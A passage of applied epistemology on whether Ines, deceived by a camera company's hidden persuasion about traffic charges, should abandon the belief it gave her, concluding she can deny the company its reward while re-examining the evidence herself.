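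One could object that keeping the belief rewards the deception. American courts often exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, even when it is reliable, so that the police have less to gain from breaking the law. Similarly, if people refused to keep any belief that a deceiver had given them, hidden persuasion would not be worth paying for. This is a serious argument about how to discourage deception, but it has no bearing on whether charges reduce traffic, and Ines would have to ignore evidence she considers good in order to punish the deceiver.

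Instead of changing her belief back, she can deny the company its reward by refusing to sign its petition, warning other people about it and asking the city not to buy its cameras. Her vote is a harder case, because voting against a charge she thinks would work would also hurt the people it would benefit.

The deception gives her a good reason to reopen the question. She has no special reason to trust her old view, since she formed it before she had seen any figures from other cities. She can now examine the evidence on both sides without the company choosing it for her, and her new rating could be higher or lower than either of her earlier ones.
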